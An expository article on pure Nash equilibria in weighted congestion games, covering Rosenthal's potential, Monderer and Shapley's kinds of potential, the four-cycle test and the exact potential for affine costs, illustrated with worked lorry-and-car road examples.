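# Pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games: where potential functions work and where they fail

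## Congestion games with players of different weights

In a congestion game, players compete for shared resources, and the cost of each resource depends on how heavily the players use it. The players might be drivers using roads, computing jobs using machines, or data flows using network links. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and incurs the sum of their costs. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973. In his version, every player adds the same amount to the load on a resource. In a weighted congestion game, each player has a weight, and heavier players add more to the load.

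Road traffic is an obvious example of players with different weights, because a lorry uses more of a lane's capacity than a car does. *Highway Assignment Modelling*, the UK transport department's guidance for traffic modellers, gives the capacity of a motorway lane as 2330 / (1 + 0.015p) vehicles an hour, where p is the percentage of heavy vehicles. Under this formula, each heavy vehicle uses as much capacity as 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 cars. Traffic models generally count flow in "passenger car units" for this reason. Players in data networks also differ in weight. In *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005), each agent has a certain amount of traffic and must send all of it along a single path, so a large flow slows a link more than a small one does.

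When all players have equal weights, a congestion game always has an outcome in which nobody wants to switch strategies, as Rosenthal proved in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers* (1973). With different weights, there may be no such outcome. The economist Igal Milchtaich credits Libman and Orda with the first counterexample, a two-player network game published in 2001.

### The game

There are n players and a finite set E of resources. Player i has a weight w_i > 0 and a finite collection S_i of strategies, each of which is a set of resources. An outcome s = (s_1, …, s_n) consists of one strategy for every player. The load x_e(s) on resource e is the total weight of the players whose strategies contain e. Every resource has a cost function c_e, and player i pays

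C_i(s) = Σ c_e(x_e(s)), summed over the resources e in s_i.

If every player has weight w_i = 1, the game is unweighted and the load on a resource is the number of players using it. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2020) assumes that costs are never negative and never fall as the load rises. *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Harks and Klimm, 2012) assumes neither, so it also covers cases such as users who split a fixed bill and each pay less as more of them join.

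In a network congestion game, the resources are the edges of a graph, and each player's strategies are the paths from its source to its destination. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) gives the unweighted definition, with one delay function per edge.

With n equal players, the cost function c_e is a list of n numbers, one for each possible number of users. When players have different weights, c_e needs a value for each possible total weight, so the cost can depend on which players use the road as well as how many. For example, with a lorry of weight 2.5 and a car of weight 1, c_e needs values at loads 1, 2.5 and 3.5.

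Suppose this lorry and this car travel between the same two towns, and each can take road A or road B. Road A is short but clogs quickly, taking 10 + 4x minutes at load x. Road B takes 20 + 2x minutes.

| Lorry's road | Car's road | Load on A | Load on B | Lorry's time | Car's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3.5 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| A | B | 2.5 | 1 | 20 | 22 |
| B | A | 1 | 2.5 | 25 | 14 |
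| B | B | 0 | 3.5 | 27 | 27 |

The only stable outcome has the lorry on A and the car on B. When both are on A, the car would save two minutes by switching to B, but the lorry would lose a minute by switching because it would add its own congestion to B. If a second car replaces the lorry, both cars drive on A, because A takes 14 minutes with one car and 18 with two, while B takes 22 with one and 24 with two.

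In this example, a lorry and a car on the same road always take the same time, whereas the UK guidance has separate speed curves for light and heavy vehicles on many roads. Player-specific costs require a different, less well-behaved model.

### Two ways of writing a player's cost

Papers on weighted games disagree about whether a player's cost is C_i(s), as above, or that sum multiplied by the player's weight. Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, set the two conventions side by side. They themselves use the weight-scaled cost

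π_i(s) = w_i · C_i(s),

and so do Goemans and colleagues, for whom an agent's latency is the size of its traffic times the delay on its path. Fotakis and co-authors, who wrote several of the early papers, leave the weight out, as do Christodoulou and colleagues.

Multiplying each player's cost by their weight does not change the pure equilibria. Since w_i is positive and player i cannot change it, w_i · C_i(t) < w_i · C_i(s) holds exactly when C_i(t) < C_i(s), so the same moves lower a player's cost in both games. In the example, the lorry's four times of 24, 20, 25 and 27 minutes become 60, 50, 62.5 and 67.5, which rank in the same order. The percentage saving from a move also stays the same, because the weight cancels. The argument does not use any special property of congestion games, and *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) relies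 on it for a model in which players can divide their traffic.

The conventions do give different totals when the players' costs are added together. A lorry's hour of delay counts once in an unscaled sum and 2.5 times in a weight-scaled sum. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018), which compares equilibria with the best achievable total, uses the weight-scaled sum.

They also come apart over potential functions, the main tool for proving that equilibria exist. A potential function is a single function P of the outcome that falls whenever a player lowers its own cost by moving. P is an exact potential if it changes by exactly the moving player's change in cost. It is a weighted potential if the two changes match up to a positive factor for each player:

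change in player i's cost = λ_i · (change in P).

An exact potential for the weight-scaled costs is thus only a weighted potential for the unscaled ones, with λ_i = 1/w_i. Two papers can disagree about whether a game has an exact potential and both be right. (Harks and colleagues list these conversions with the factors upside down relative to their own definition. Whether a weighted potential exists is the same either way.)

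The notation is also easy to confuse. Christodoulou and colleagues write w_i for a player's weight. Harks and colleagues write d_i, for demand, and use w_i for the factors of a weighted potential, which need not be related to the players' weights. Here w_i is always a player's weight and λ_i is always a factor.

### Pure and mixed equilibria

A pure Nash equilibrium is an outcome s in which no player can lower its cost by changing only its own strategy. In symbols, C_i(s) ≤ C_i(t_i, s_−i) for every player i and every strategy t_i in S_i, where s_−i denotes the other players' strategies. The outcome with the lorry on A and the car on B is a pure Nash equilibrium.

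Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's strategies. Each player draws from its distribution independently. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its expected cost by changing only its own distribution. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, and *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020) uses this theorem for weighted games that may have no pure equilibrium.

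Some two-by-two games have no pure equilibrium. Suppose a smuggler and a customs officer each choose the north road or the south road. The smuggler has a cost of 1 if they meet, and the officer has a cost of 1 if they do not. Each cell gives the smuggler's cost and then the officer's.

| | Officer north | Officer south |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler north | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Smuggler south | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

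In every cell somebody pays 1 and could pay 0 by changing roads, so there is no pure equilibrium. For the mixed one, let the officer go north with probability q. The smuggler then expects to pay q on the north road and 1 − q on the south road, and is willing to randomise only if q = 1/2. The same calculation puts the smuggler's probability at 1/2, and each expects to pay 1/2. (The two do not share a cost function: company makes a road worse for the smuggler and better for the officer. Weighted congestion games without a pure equilibrium are harder to build, because everyone on a road pays the same cost per unit of weight.)

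A mixed equilibrium always exists, but a pure one is still worth looking for. Goemans and colleagues call randomised play unrealistic in many games, and Harks and Klimm say much the same. Neither paper argues the point at length, but it is easy to see in routing and scheduling. Whichever roads the smuggler and the officer pick by coin toss, one of them would rather have taken the other road. This doesn't matter if they choose only once, but a commuter who drives every morning can switch tomorrow, and a computing job on a crowded machine can often move. Once players have seen what everyone did, they will all keep their choices only if those choices form a pure equilibrium.

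Randomising between routes is different from dividing traffic between them. Rosenthal gives a small example with one traveller and two roads whose travel time is the square root of the flow. A traveller who chooses a road by tossing a coin puts all the flow on that road, so the trip takes 1 unit of time. If the flow is instead split equally between the roads, each half takes about 0.71.

### Improving moves and cycles

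According to Harks and Klimm, the designer of such a system wants a stable outcome to exist and wants players who consider only their own immediate advantage to reach one.

An improving move is a change of strategy by a single player that lowers that player's cost, even if another change would lower it more. An improvement path is a sequence of outcomes in which each step is an improving move. If the lorry starts on B and the car on A, the lorry moves to A and saves a minute, then the car moves to B and saves two minutes. The path ends there because neither can save time by moving again.

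An improvement cycle is an improvement path that returns to its starting point. The smuggler and the officer have one of length four. Starting with both in the north, the smuggler moves south, the officer follows, the smuggler moves back north, and the officer follows again. Each move is an improvement for the player who makes it.

A game has the finite improvement property if it has no improvement cycles. Every finite game with this property has a pure equilibrium. If players start from any outcome and make improving moves in any order, no outcome can repeat, since that would close a cycle. There are finitely many outcomes, so the moves must stop, and they can stop only at an outcome where no player has an improving move, which is a pure equilibrium. Any game with a potential function P has the property, because P falls with every improving move and so can never return to an earlier value.

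The converse is false, so proving that a game has cycles does not prove that it has no pure equilibrium. For example, the smuggler and the officer could have a third option, staying at home. If both stay at home, they pay nothing, and if only one does, both pay 2. Both staying at home is then a pure equilibrium, since a player who leaves alone pays 2 instead of 0, but the cycle between the two roads remains. Some results on weighted games concern cycles, and others concern whether a pure equilibrium exists.

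Even when play is certain to settle, it can take a long time. Goemans and colleagues cite a result of Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar that players in routing games can need exponentially many moves to settle, even if each mover picks its best option. For games in which play may never settle, Goemans and colleagues propose a substitute called a sink equilibrium, a set of outcomes that players who always make their best moves can circulate within but never leave. In the original smuggling game, it consists of all four cells. Every finite game has a sink equilibrium, but it is a weaker prediction because it allows traffic to keep shifting for ever.

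### What a modeller can restrict

Weighted congestion games do not always have a pure Nash equilibrium. Guaranteeing one requires restrictions on the cost functions, the strategy sets or the number of players.

Harks and Klimm argue for focusing on the cost functions. A designer usually does not know how many users will turn up, how heavy they will be or where they want to go. But the designer often controls the technology, such as the order in which a router serves its queue, and this determines how delay grows with load. Harks and Klimm call a set of cost functions consistent if every weighted congestion game built from it has a pure equilibrium, whatever the strategy sets, the weights and the number of players. A single game without a pure equilibrium disqualifies the whole set, even if most games with those costs have one. Two families of cost functions matter most in practice. Road planners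 commonly use a fourth power of the load, which goes back to the U.S. Bureau of Public Roads. Telecommunications engineers use 1/(u − x) for a link of capacity u, a delay that grows without limit as the load x approaches u.

The alternative is to allow any cost function that never falls as the load rises, and to restrict the players' strategies instead. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that a pure equilibrium exists if each player's strategies form the bases of a matroid. Roughly, this means that a player can get from any strategy to any other by swapping one resource at a time. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (2024) restates and extends this theorem. Scheduling often meets the condition, as when a job needs one machine out of ten. Routing mostly does not, because a route is a set of roads that only work together.

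The number of players matters because some cycles can occur only with three or more players. Harks and Klimm show that if every link has the same delay function 1/(u − x), all two-player games have a pure equilibrium, but some three-player games have none. Two carriers that share a set of identical links could therefore rely on the two-player result, but a road planner, who has to account for many drivers, could not.

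## Rosenthal's potential function and what a potential guarantees

Rosenthal's existence proof for equal players works by writing down a potential function. Take any outcome s and imagine that the players arrive one at a time, each paying for its resources at the load it finds there, itself included. On a resource with three users, the first pays c_e(1), the second c_e(2) and the third c_e(3). Rosenthal's potential is the total of these payments:

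P(s) = Σ (c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(x_e(s))), summed over all resources e in E.

A resource with no users contributes nothing. The payments are imaginary, because in the game itself all three users pay c_e(3).

Now let player i switch from s_i to t_i while everybody else stays put. On each resource that player i leaves, the load drops by one and the sum loses its last term, c_e(x_e(s)), which is what player i was paying there. On each resource that player i joins, the load rises by one and the sum gains the term c_e(x_e(s) + 1), which is what player i will now pay. On every other resource the load stays the same. Everything else cancels, so

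P(t_i, s_−i) − P(s) = (costs on resources joined) − (costs on resources left) = C_i(t_i, s_−i) − C_i(s).

P is therefore an exact potential, which guarantees a pure equilibrium. The game has finitely many outcomes, so at least one of them minimizes P. No player can lower its cost at that outcome by changing only its own strategy, because the change would also lower P.

The argument works for any strategy sets and for cost functions that rise, fall or are negative, but it requires players of equal weight. With equal weights, the total doesn't depend on the order of arrival, so whoever is about to move can be treated as the last to have arrived. But if the lorry and the car from the earlier example share road A, the total is 20 + 24 = 44 when the lorry arrives first and 14 + 24 = 38 when the car does. Players with different weights need a different potential, which exists for some cost functions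 but not others.

### Three cars on two roads

Suppose three cars, each of weight 1, choose between two roads. Road A takes 14, 18 or 22 minutes with one, two or three cars on it, and road B takes 22, 24 or 26.

| Cars on A | Time on A | Time on B | Total time | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 26 | 78 | 22 + 24 + 26 = 72 |
| 1 | 14 | 24 | 62 | 14 + 22 + 24 = 60 |
| 2 | 18 | 22 | 58 | 14 + 18 + 22 = 54 |
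| 3 | 22 | – | 66 | 14 + 18 + 22 = 54 |

If all three cars start on B, the first to switch cuts its time from 26 minutes to 14, and P also falls by 12. The second goes from 24 minutes to 18, and P falls by 6. The third would take 22 minutes on either road, so switching would not shorten its trip and would leave P at 54. The game is therefore in equilibrium with either two or three cars on A.

P differs from the total travel time. If the third car moves to A, its own trip takes just as long, but each of the other trips takes four minutes longer and the total rises from 58 to 66. If road A took 21 minutes with three cars instead of 22, the third car would switch to save a minute, and P would fall to 53 while the total rose to 63. A switch that shortens the driver's own trip always lowers P, even when it raises the total.

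An exact potential also limits the number of improving moves players can make. When all costs are whole numbers of minutes, each improving move lowers P by at least 1, so three cars starting on B can make at most 72 − 54 = 18 moves, though they actually make two. In large games this limit can be enormous, and finding an equilibrium can be hard even though one must exist. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) studies one version of this problem, minimizing P, and classifies its difficulty by how many resources a player can use at once.

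### Four kinds of potential

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned Rosenthal's potential function into a general theory in *Potential Games* (1996). According to Kukushkin's *A universal construction generating potential games* (2016), congestion games were the main example they had in mind. They define four kinds of potential, which differ in how closely a change in P must match the change in cost for the player who moves.

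| Potential | Condition whenever player i changes strategy |
|---|---|
| Exact | Change in C_i = change in P |
| Weighted | Change in C_i = λ_i · (change in P), with λ_i > 0 |
| Ordinal | C_i falls if and only if P falls |
| Generalised ordinal | If C_i falls, then P falls |

Every potential in the table also satisfies the conditions in the rows below it. An exact potential is a weighted potential with every λ_i equal to 1. A weighted potential is ordinal because multiplying by a positive factor never changes a sign. An ordinal potential satisfies the generalised condition by definition.

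None of these implications can be reversed. For example, if two drivers share the roads and the first measures time in seconds while the second uses minutes, Rosenthal's P is a weighted potential with a factor of 60 for the first driver, but the game no longer has an exact potential.

A game can have an ordinal potential but no weighted potential. Suppose two drivers each choose between roads A and B. Driver 2 always saves one minute by taking A. Driver 1 saves one minute by taking A if driver 2 is on A, and two minutes if driver 2 is on B. Both drivers always prefer A, so the number of cars on B is an ordinal potential. Now suppose both start on A, driver 1 moves to B, driver 2 moves to B, driver 1 returns to A, and then driver 2 returns to A. A weighted potential would have to change by 1/λ_1 + 1/λ_2 − 2/λ_1 − 1/λ_2 = −1/λ_1 over these four moves, but its total change must be zero because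 the drivers end where they began.

Ordinal and generalised ordinal potentials differ in how they treat moves that leave the mover's cost unchanged. An ordinal potential must stay level on such a move, because the move can also be made in reverse. In the earlier example, the smuggler has cost 1 when the two meet, and the customs officer has cost 1 when they do not. If the officer gets no credit for an arrest on the north road, the officer also has cost 1 when they meet there. Starting with both in the north, the smuggler moves south, the officer follows, and the smuggler returns north, each lowering their own cost. The officer can then return north, which restores the starting position but leaves the officer's cost unchanged. An ordinal potential would have to fall three times, stay level once and end at its starting value, which is impossible. A generalised ordinal potential can rise on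 the last move, so it can take the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 on the four outcomes in the order they are reached.

A cycle like this one, in which no mover loses and at least one gains, is a weak improvement cycle. Voorneveld and Norde (1996), in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games*, showed that a finite game has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no weak improvement cycles.

Even the weakest condition in the table guarantees a pure equilibrium in a finite game, because a function that decreases with every improving move rules out improvement cycles.

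Conversely, a finite game with no improvement cycles always has a generalised ordinal potential. Milchtaich (2026) gives a short proof in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*. Let L(s) be the number of moves in the longest improvement path from s. Without cycles, no path visits an outcome twice, so L(s) is finite. If an improving move leads from s to t, then adding that move to the start of the longest path from t gives a path from s with one more move, so L(s) ≥ L(t) + 1. L therefore falls with every improving move. For the three cars, L is 2 when all of them are on B, 1 when one is on A, and 0 otherwise.

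This potential is of little use for proving that a game has an equilibrium, because we must first know that there are no cycles before we can define L. Rosenthal's formula, by contrast, depends only on the loads.

Exact and weighted potentials are also useful when players randomise. When a player changes strategy, their expected cost changes by λ_i times the change in the expected value of P. An ordinal potential gives only the sign of each cost change, which does not generally determine the sign of the average change. Harks and colleagues use this property of exact and weighted potentials to extend their results to mixed strategies. They also cite Monderer and Shapley's proof that fictitious play converges to equilibrium in games with a weighted potential. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best reply to how often the others have used each of their strategies so far.

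### Equilibria without a potential

A game can have a pure equilibrium but no potential of any kind, as in the smuggling game with the option of staying at home. Players caught in that game's cycle can never reach its equilibrium by improving moves. In other games, players can cycle, but some sequence of improving moves always leads from the cycle to an equilibrium.

Suppose that arrests in the north count again, and that the officer sees which road the smuggler chooses before choosing one. The officer's strategy is now a plan that specifies a response to each road. Two of these plans are to always go north and to always go south. If the officer switches between these two, the earlier cycle of four improving moves returns, so the game has no potential. But the officer can also plan to follow the smuggler. Against that plan, the smuggler's cost is 1 on either road and the officer's cost is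 0, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

From any outcome of this game, the players can reach an equilibrium in at most two improving moves. If the officer is missing the smuggler, the officer can switch to following. If the officer is catching the smuggler with a fixed plan, the smuggler can change roads, and then the officer can switch to following.

Milchtaich calls a game weakly acyclic if every outcome has at least one improvement path leading to an equilibrium. Every finite game in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves has this property. The cycles in such games require players to change their plans for situations that play does not currently reach. In the example, the officer who switches from "always south" to "always north" also worsens the response to the road the smuggler has not taken. The cycles disappear if players revise their plans only at points that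 play reaches.

A weakly acyclic game has what Milchtaich calls a weak potential, such as the number of improving moves needed to reach the nearest equilibrium. At every outcome that is not an equilibrium, some improving move lowers the weak potential, though others may raise it. If the movers and their improving moves are chosen at random, play will eventually reach an equilibrium, but some fixed orders can keep it going forever. A true potential gives a system designer a stronger guarantee, because in a finite game improving moves then lead to an equilibrium in any order.

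### The four-cycle test

Rosenthal showed that a game had an exact potential by finding one. Monderer and Shapley gave a test that can also show that a game has none. In the test, two players each switch between two strategies while everyone else's strategies stay fixed. The first player switches, then the second, then the first switches back, and then the second does. At each step, only the change in the moving player's cost counts. A finite game has an exact potential if and only if these four changes sum to zero for every choice of the two players, their strategies and the others' fixed strategies.

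One direction is immediate, because if P is an exact potential, the sum equals the total change in P along a route that returns to its starting point, and that change is zero.

Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, proves the other direction by constructing the potential. Some starting outcome has the value 0. The value of P at any other outcome is the sum of the movers' cost changes along a route that reaches it by changing one player's strategy at a time. P is well defined if all routes to the same outcome give the same sum. Because the cost changes around each four-cycle sum to zero, two consecutive moves by different players have the same combined cost change in either order. Swapping neighbouring moves and merging consecutive moves by the same player turns any route into any other with the same endpoints, so all the sums agree.

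Here is the test for two cars on roads A and B, then for the lorry and the car. Every vehicle starts on A, and the lorry is the first vehicle in its game.

| Move | Two cars | Lorry and car |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle, A to B | 18 to 22: +4 | 24 to 25: +1 |
| Second vehicle, A to B | 14 to 24: +10 | 14 to 27: +13 |
| First vehicle, B to A | 24 to 14: −10 | 27 to 20: −7 |
| Second vehicle, B to A | 22 to 18: −4 | 22 to 24: +2 |
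| Sum | 0 | +9 |

The two cars pass. The lorry and the car fail, although their game does have a pure equilibrium.

The sum is zero when the two players affect each other equally. With two cars, switching from A to B adds 4 minutes to a car's trip if the other car is on A and 10 if it is on B, a difference of 6 for each car. With a lorry and a car, the effects are unequal. The switch adds 1 minute to the lorry's trip if the car is on A and 7 if it is on B, also a difference of 6. But it saves the car 2 minutes if the lorry is on A and adds 13 if the lorry is on B, a difference of 15. Luckraz compares the requirement of equal effects to the rule in calculus that mixed partial derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation.

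The lorry's effect on the car is 2.5 times the car's effect on the lorry, which is also the ratio of their weights. Multiplying the lorry's times by 2.5 makes the two effects equal and the sum zero. The original game therefore has a weighted potential, though whether this rescaling works depends on the roads' cost functions. No positive factors can equalise the effects in the smuggler and officer's original game, because those effects have opposite signs. When the officer moves from north to south, the smuggler's cost of making the same switch rises by 2, but when the smuggler moves from north to south, the officer's cost of making the same switch falls by 2.

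Kukushkin works out what this means for a single resource whose users all incur the same cost. Unless every potential user is present, the cost may depend on how many users there are but not on who they are. If a resource breaks this condition, adding it to some congestion game that has an exact potential leaves the game without one. To see why, suppose there are two potential users, whose costs are a_1 and a_2 when each is alone on the resource, and b for each when they share it. Player 2's arrival raises player 1's cost by b − a_1, and player 1's arrival raises player 2's cost by b − a_2. These increases are equal only if a_1 = a_2, whatever b is. On road A, a_1 and a_2 differ, because the lorry alone takes 20 minutes and the car alone takes 14.

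The test requires a limited amount of checking. With three cars and two roads each, the eight outcomes form the corners of a cube, and the four-cycles to check are its six faces. No comparable shortcut exists for generalised ordinal potentials, because a game can have long improvement cycles without having any of length four. Milchtaich cites a result of Takahashi and Yamamori on games that still have a pure equilibrium however the players' strategy sets are restricted. In some of these games, improving moves from some outcomes never reach an equilibrium.

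### Exact potential games are congestion games

Every unweighted congestion game has an exact potential, and Monderer and Shapley proved the converse. Given any finite game with an exact potential, one can relabel each strategy as a set of resources and choose cost functions to get an unweighted congestion game with the same costs in every outcome. *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, 1999) gives an easier proof.

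The construction starts by splitting each player's cost in two. When player i moves, C_i and P change by the same amount, so the difference between them cannot depend on player i's own strategy. Hence

C_i(s) = P(s) + D_i(s_−i)

for some function D_i of the other players' strategies. The first part is a coordination game, in which everyone pays the same. The second is a dummy game, in which players cannot influence their own costs. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* characterises potential games in these terms. For the two cars, P is 32 when both are on A, 36 when they are on different roads and 46 when both are on B. D_i is −14 if the other car is on A and −22 if it is on B. When both are on A, each car pays 32 − 14 = 18, as it should.

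The coordination part has one resource for each outcome of the original game. A player who chooses a strategy uses the resources of all the outcomes in which it plays that strategy. In outcome s, the resource for s is therefore the only one that all n players use. The resource for s costs each user P(s) when all n players use it and nothing when fewer do, so every player's cost from these resources in outcome s is P(s).

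The dummy part uses one resource for each player i and each combination t_−i of the other players' strategies. Player i always uses this resource, and each other player j uses it unless j plays t_j. Player i is therefore alone on it exactly when the others play t_−i. The resource costs D_i(t_−i) with one user and nothing with more, so in outcome s player i incurs a total cost of D_i(s_−i) from the resources created for i. The other players incur no cost from these resources because they are never alone on them.

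For the two cars, this replaces two roads with eight resources. One resource is free for a single user and costs 32 with two, and another costs −14 with one user and 0 with two. Real roads do not behave like this, so a game with an exact potential need not describe congestion in any ordinary sense. But every finite game with an exact potential is already in Rosenthal's class, so enlarging the class would add games that do not have one.

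According to *Representation of finite games as network congestion games*, every finite game can be written as a weighted network congestion game. That includes the game between the smuggler and the officer, which has no pure Nash equilibrium. No general existence theorem can therefore hold for weighted players without restrictions on the network or the cost functions.

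## Potential functions for affine and exponential costs

When the lorry and the car share road A, Rosenthal's sum depends on which is imagined to arrive first. The sum adds each vehicle's cost on arrival without multiplying it by the vehicle's weight. With that multiplication, the total is 2.5 × 20 + 1 × 24 = 74 if the lorry arrives first and 1 × 14 + 2.5 × 24 = 74 if the car does. The total no longer depends on the order, so Rosenthal's argument works again.

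Multiplying by the weights works here because the travel time on road A is an affine function of the load x, meaning it has the form ax + b. It does not work for every cost function. Suppose players of weights 1 and 2 join one resource in turn, and each incurs, on joining, its cost multiplied by its weight.

| Cost function | Weight 1 joins first | Weight 2 joins first |
|---|---|---|
| c(x) = x | 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 | 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7 |
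| c(x) = x² | 1 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 | 2 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 17 |

When two players with weights 1 and 2 share a resource, the one who joins second has a higher cost than it would have alone. With c(x) = x, the increase is the product of the weights, which is 2 in either order. With c(x) = x², the increase is 2 × (9 − 4) = 10 if the heavier player joins second and 1 × (9 − 1) = 8 if the lighter player does.

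*Assignment 4*, a problem sheet by Hoefer, Varricchio and Schecker (2022), shows why the order matters by splitting the proof into two steps. Let P(s) be the total of the weight-scaled payments when the players join in the order 1, 2, …, n. Player n joins last, so nobody else's payment depends on what player n does. For any cost functions, if player n switches strategy, P therefore changes by exactly the change in player n's weight-scaled cost. The second step shows that the total is the same in every order, so any player can be placed last and P is an exact potential. With c(x) = x², the total can depend on the order, so the argument works only for player n.

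### The potential for affine costs

In *Selfish unsplittable flows*, Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis (2005) found a potential for weighted games with affine costs. It has a closed form that does not depend on the order in which players join.

Take a resource with cost ax + b. A player of weight w_i who joins it pays w_i times b, plus a·w_i times the sum of its own weight and the weights already there. Adding up the payments of all the users gives three kinds of term:

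- b·w_i for each user, which makes b times the load in total
- a·w_i² for each user
- a·w_i·w_j for each pair of users, because whichever of the two joins later pays for the presence of the other

The square of the load contains each w_i² once and each product w_i·w_j twice. The products therefore sum to half of (load² − the sum of the squared weights), and the total for resource e is

P_e(s) = (a_e/2) · (x_e² + Σ w_i²) + b_e · x_e, where the sum runs over the users of e.

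The potential P(s) is the sum of P_e(s) over all resources. If every weight is 1, it reduces to Rosenthal's sum.

To check the formula for a general move, suppose a player of weight w joins a resource whose load was y. The load term x_e² grows by 2yw + w², and the sum of squared weights grows by w². P_e therefore grows by

(a_e/2) · (2yw + 2w²) + b_e · w = w · (a_e(y + w) + b_e),

which is the player's weight-scaled cost on the resource it has joined. Leaving a resource reverses the calculation, and resources that the player keeps contribute no change. Hence P changes by exactly the change in the mover's weight-scaled cost. The calculation allows any strategy sets, any weights and any signs for a and b.

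In *Selfish unsplittable flows*, Fotakis and colleagues use unscaled costs, for which P is only a weighted potential. The abstract therefore does not contradict the result above when it reports that games with different demands are "no longer isomorphic to exact potential games", even in very simple cases.

### An example with two equilibria

Suppose player 1 has weight 1, player 2 has weight 2, and each chooses one of two resources. Resource f costs x at load x, and resource g costs x + 1. The table gives the unscaled costs.

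| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | f | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| f | g | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| g | f | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| g | g | 4 | 4 | 10 |

For the outcome (g, f), with player 1 on g and player 2 on f, the formula gives ½(1 + 1) + 1 = 2 for resource g and ½(4 + 4) = 4 for resource f. This outcome minimises P, so it is an equilibrium. Moving to f would raise player 1's cost from 2 to 3, and moving to g would raise player 2's cost from 2 to 4.

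The outcome (f, g) is also an equilibrium, although it does not minimise P. Moving would raise player 1's cost from 1 to 4, and player 2's cost is 3 on either resource. Since player 2 is indifferent, it may move to f, which leaves P at 7. Player 1 can then reduce its cost by 1 by moving to g, which takes the players to (g, f), where they stay.

Minimising P also limits how bad an equilibrium can be. Sagnol and Borndörfer (2013), in *Lecture #6 Notes*, use a potential twice as large as P and write it as the sum of two totals. One is the players' combined weight-scaled cost. The other is what they would pay in total if each had its resources to itself. When a and b are non-negative, nobody pays more alone than in company, so P lies between half the combined cost and the whole of it. If s minimises P and t is the outcome with the lowest combined cost, then

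cost(s) ≤ 2P(s) ≤ 2P(t) ≤ 2 · cost(t).

Every weighted game with such costs thus has a pure equilibrium whose combined cost is at most twice the lowest possible. Giannakopoulos and Poças (2020) get the same factor of two in *A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games*, as a special case of a bound for polynomial costs.

### What the squared weights do

In the example, the squared weights add 2.5 to P in every outcome, so leaving them out would make no difference. They matter when a player can choose between resources whose costs rise at different rates. Suppose a player of weight 2 is alone and chooses between a resource that costs 2x and one that costs x + 1. Its weight-scaled cost is 8 on the first and 6 on the second, but without the squared weights, P would be 4 for both.

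Giannakopoulos and Poças's construction shows where this term comes from. For each resource, they take the area under the cost function from 0 to the current load and add a constant multiple of Σ w_i · c(w_i), summed over its users. With c(x) = x and a multiple of ½, this is the affine potential.

When a player joins a resource, the area under the cost curve grows by less than the player's cost, because the area counts the cost at each load as it rises, while the player incurs the final cost on all of its weight. With c(x) = x, a player of weight w who joins a load of y adds w(y + w/2) to the area but incurs a cost of w(y + w). The shortfall is w²/2 for every y, so a fixed term for each player on the resource can correct it. With c(x) = x², the shortfall is w²y + 2w³/3, which depends on y, so no fixed term can correct it.

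### How quickly the players settle

If the weights are whole numbers and every resource has cost x, each improving move lowers the mover's cost by at least 1 and P by at least the mover's weight. P is at most W² times the number of resources, where W is the total weight of all players, so the number of improving moves is also at most this product. This limit is reasonable for small weights but useless for very large ones.

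In *Algorithms for pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games*, Panagopoulou and Spirakis (2007) tested whether play takes that long. They simulated 10 to 100 users on nine networks, with all users travelling between the same two points. Some weights were as large as 10^(n/10), which is ten billion for n = 100 users. At each step, the lightest user with a better path moved to its best one. They chose this order to make the potential fall as slowly as possible, since a light user's move lowers P by less than a heavy user's move that saves the same time.

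The users still settled quickly. They took fewer than roughly n · log W steps for three of the four ways of assigning weights. When the weights were random, the limit was nearer n² · log W. Starting from an allocation in which the heaviest users chose their paths first reduced the number of steps further. Panagopoulou and Spirakis conjectured that the process always ends in a number of steps polynomial in n and log W.

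The simulations only modestly support this. Fawcett (2008), in the review *Algorithms for Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, noted that the networks were all of similar size and that the comparison curve differed from network to network, apparently fitted by hand. For affine games in general, fast convergence is unlikely to be provable. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *ρ/(1-ε)-approximate pure Nash equilibria algorithms for weighted congestion games and their runtimes*, cite a proof that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete even when all weights are equal, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of other local-search problems. The proof does not settle the conjecture, which concerns users who share a start and a destination.

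### Weights that vary

The affine potential is a sum of totals, one for each resource, so a player's weight can differ from one resource to another. Harks and colleagues give the example of scheduling, where a job may take two hours on one machine and five on another. Each machine has a price per hour that rises with its total load, and a job pays that price multiplied by its own hours on the machine. If the prices are affine, an exact potential still exists. It is the sum of what each job pays on joining when the jobs are added one at a time. The costs must include the multiplication by hours, because a job whose hours vary by machine has no single weight by which to divide its cost.

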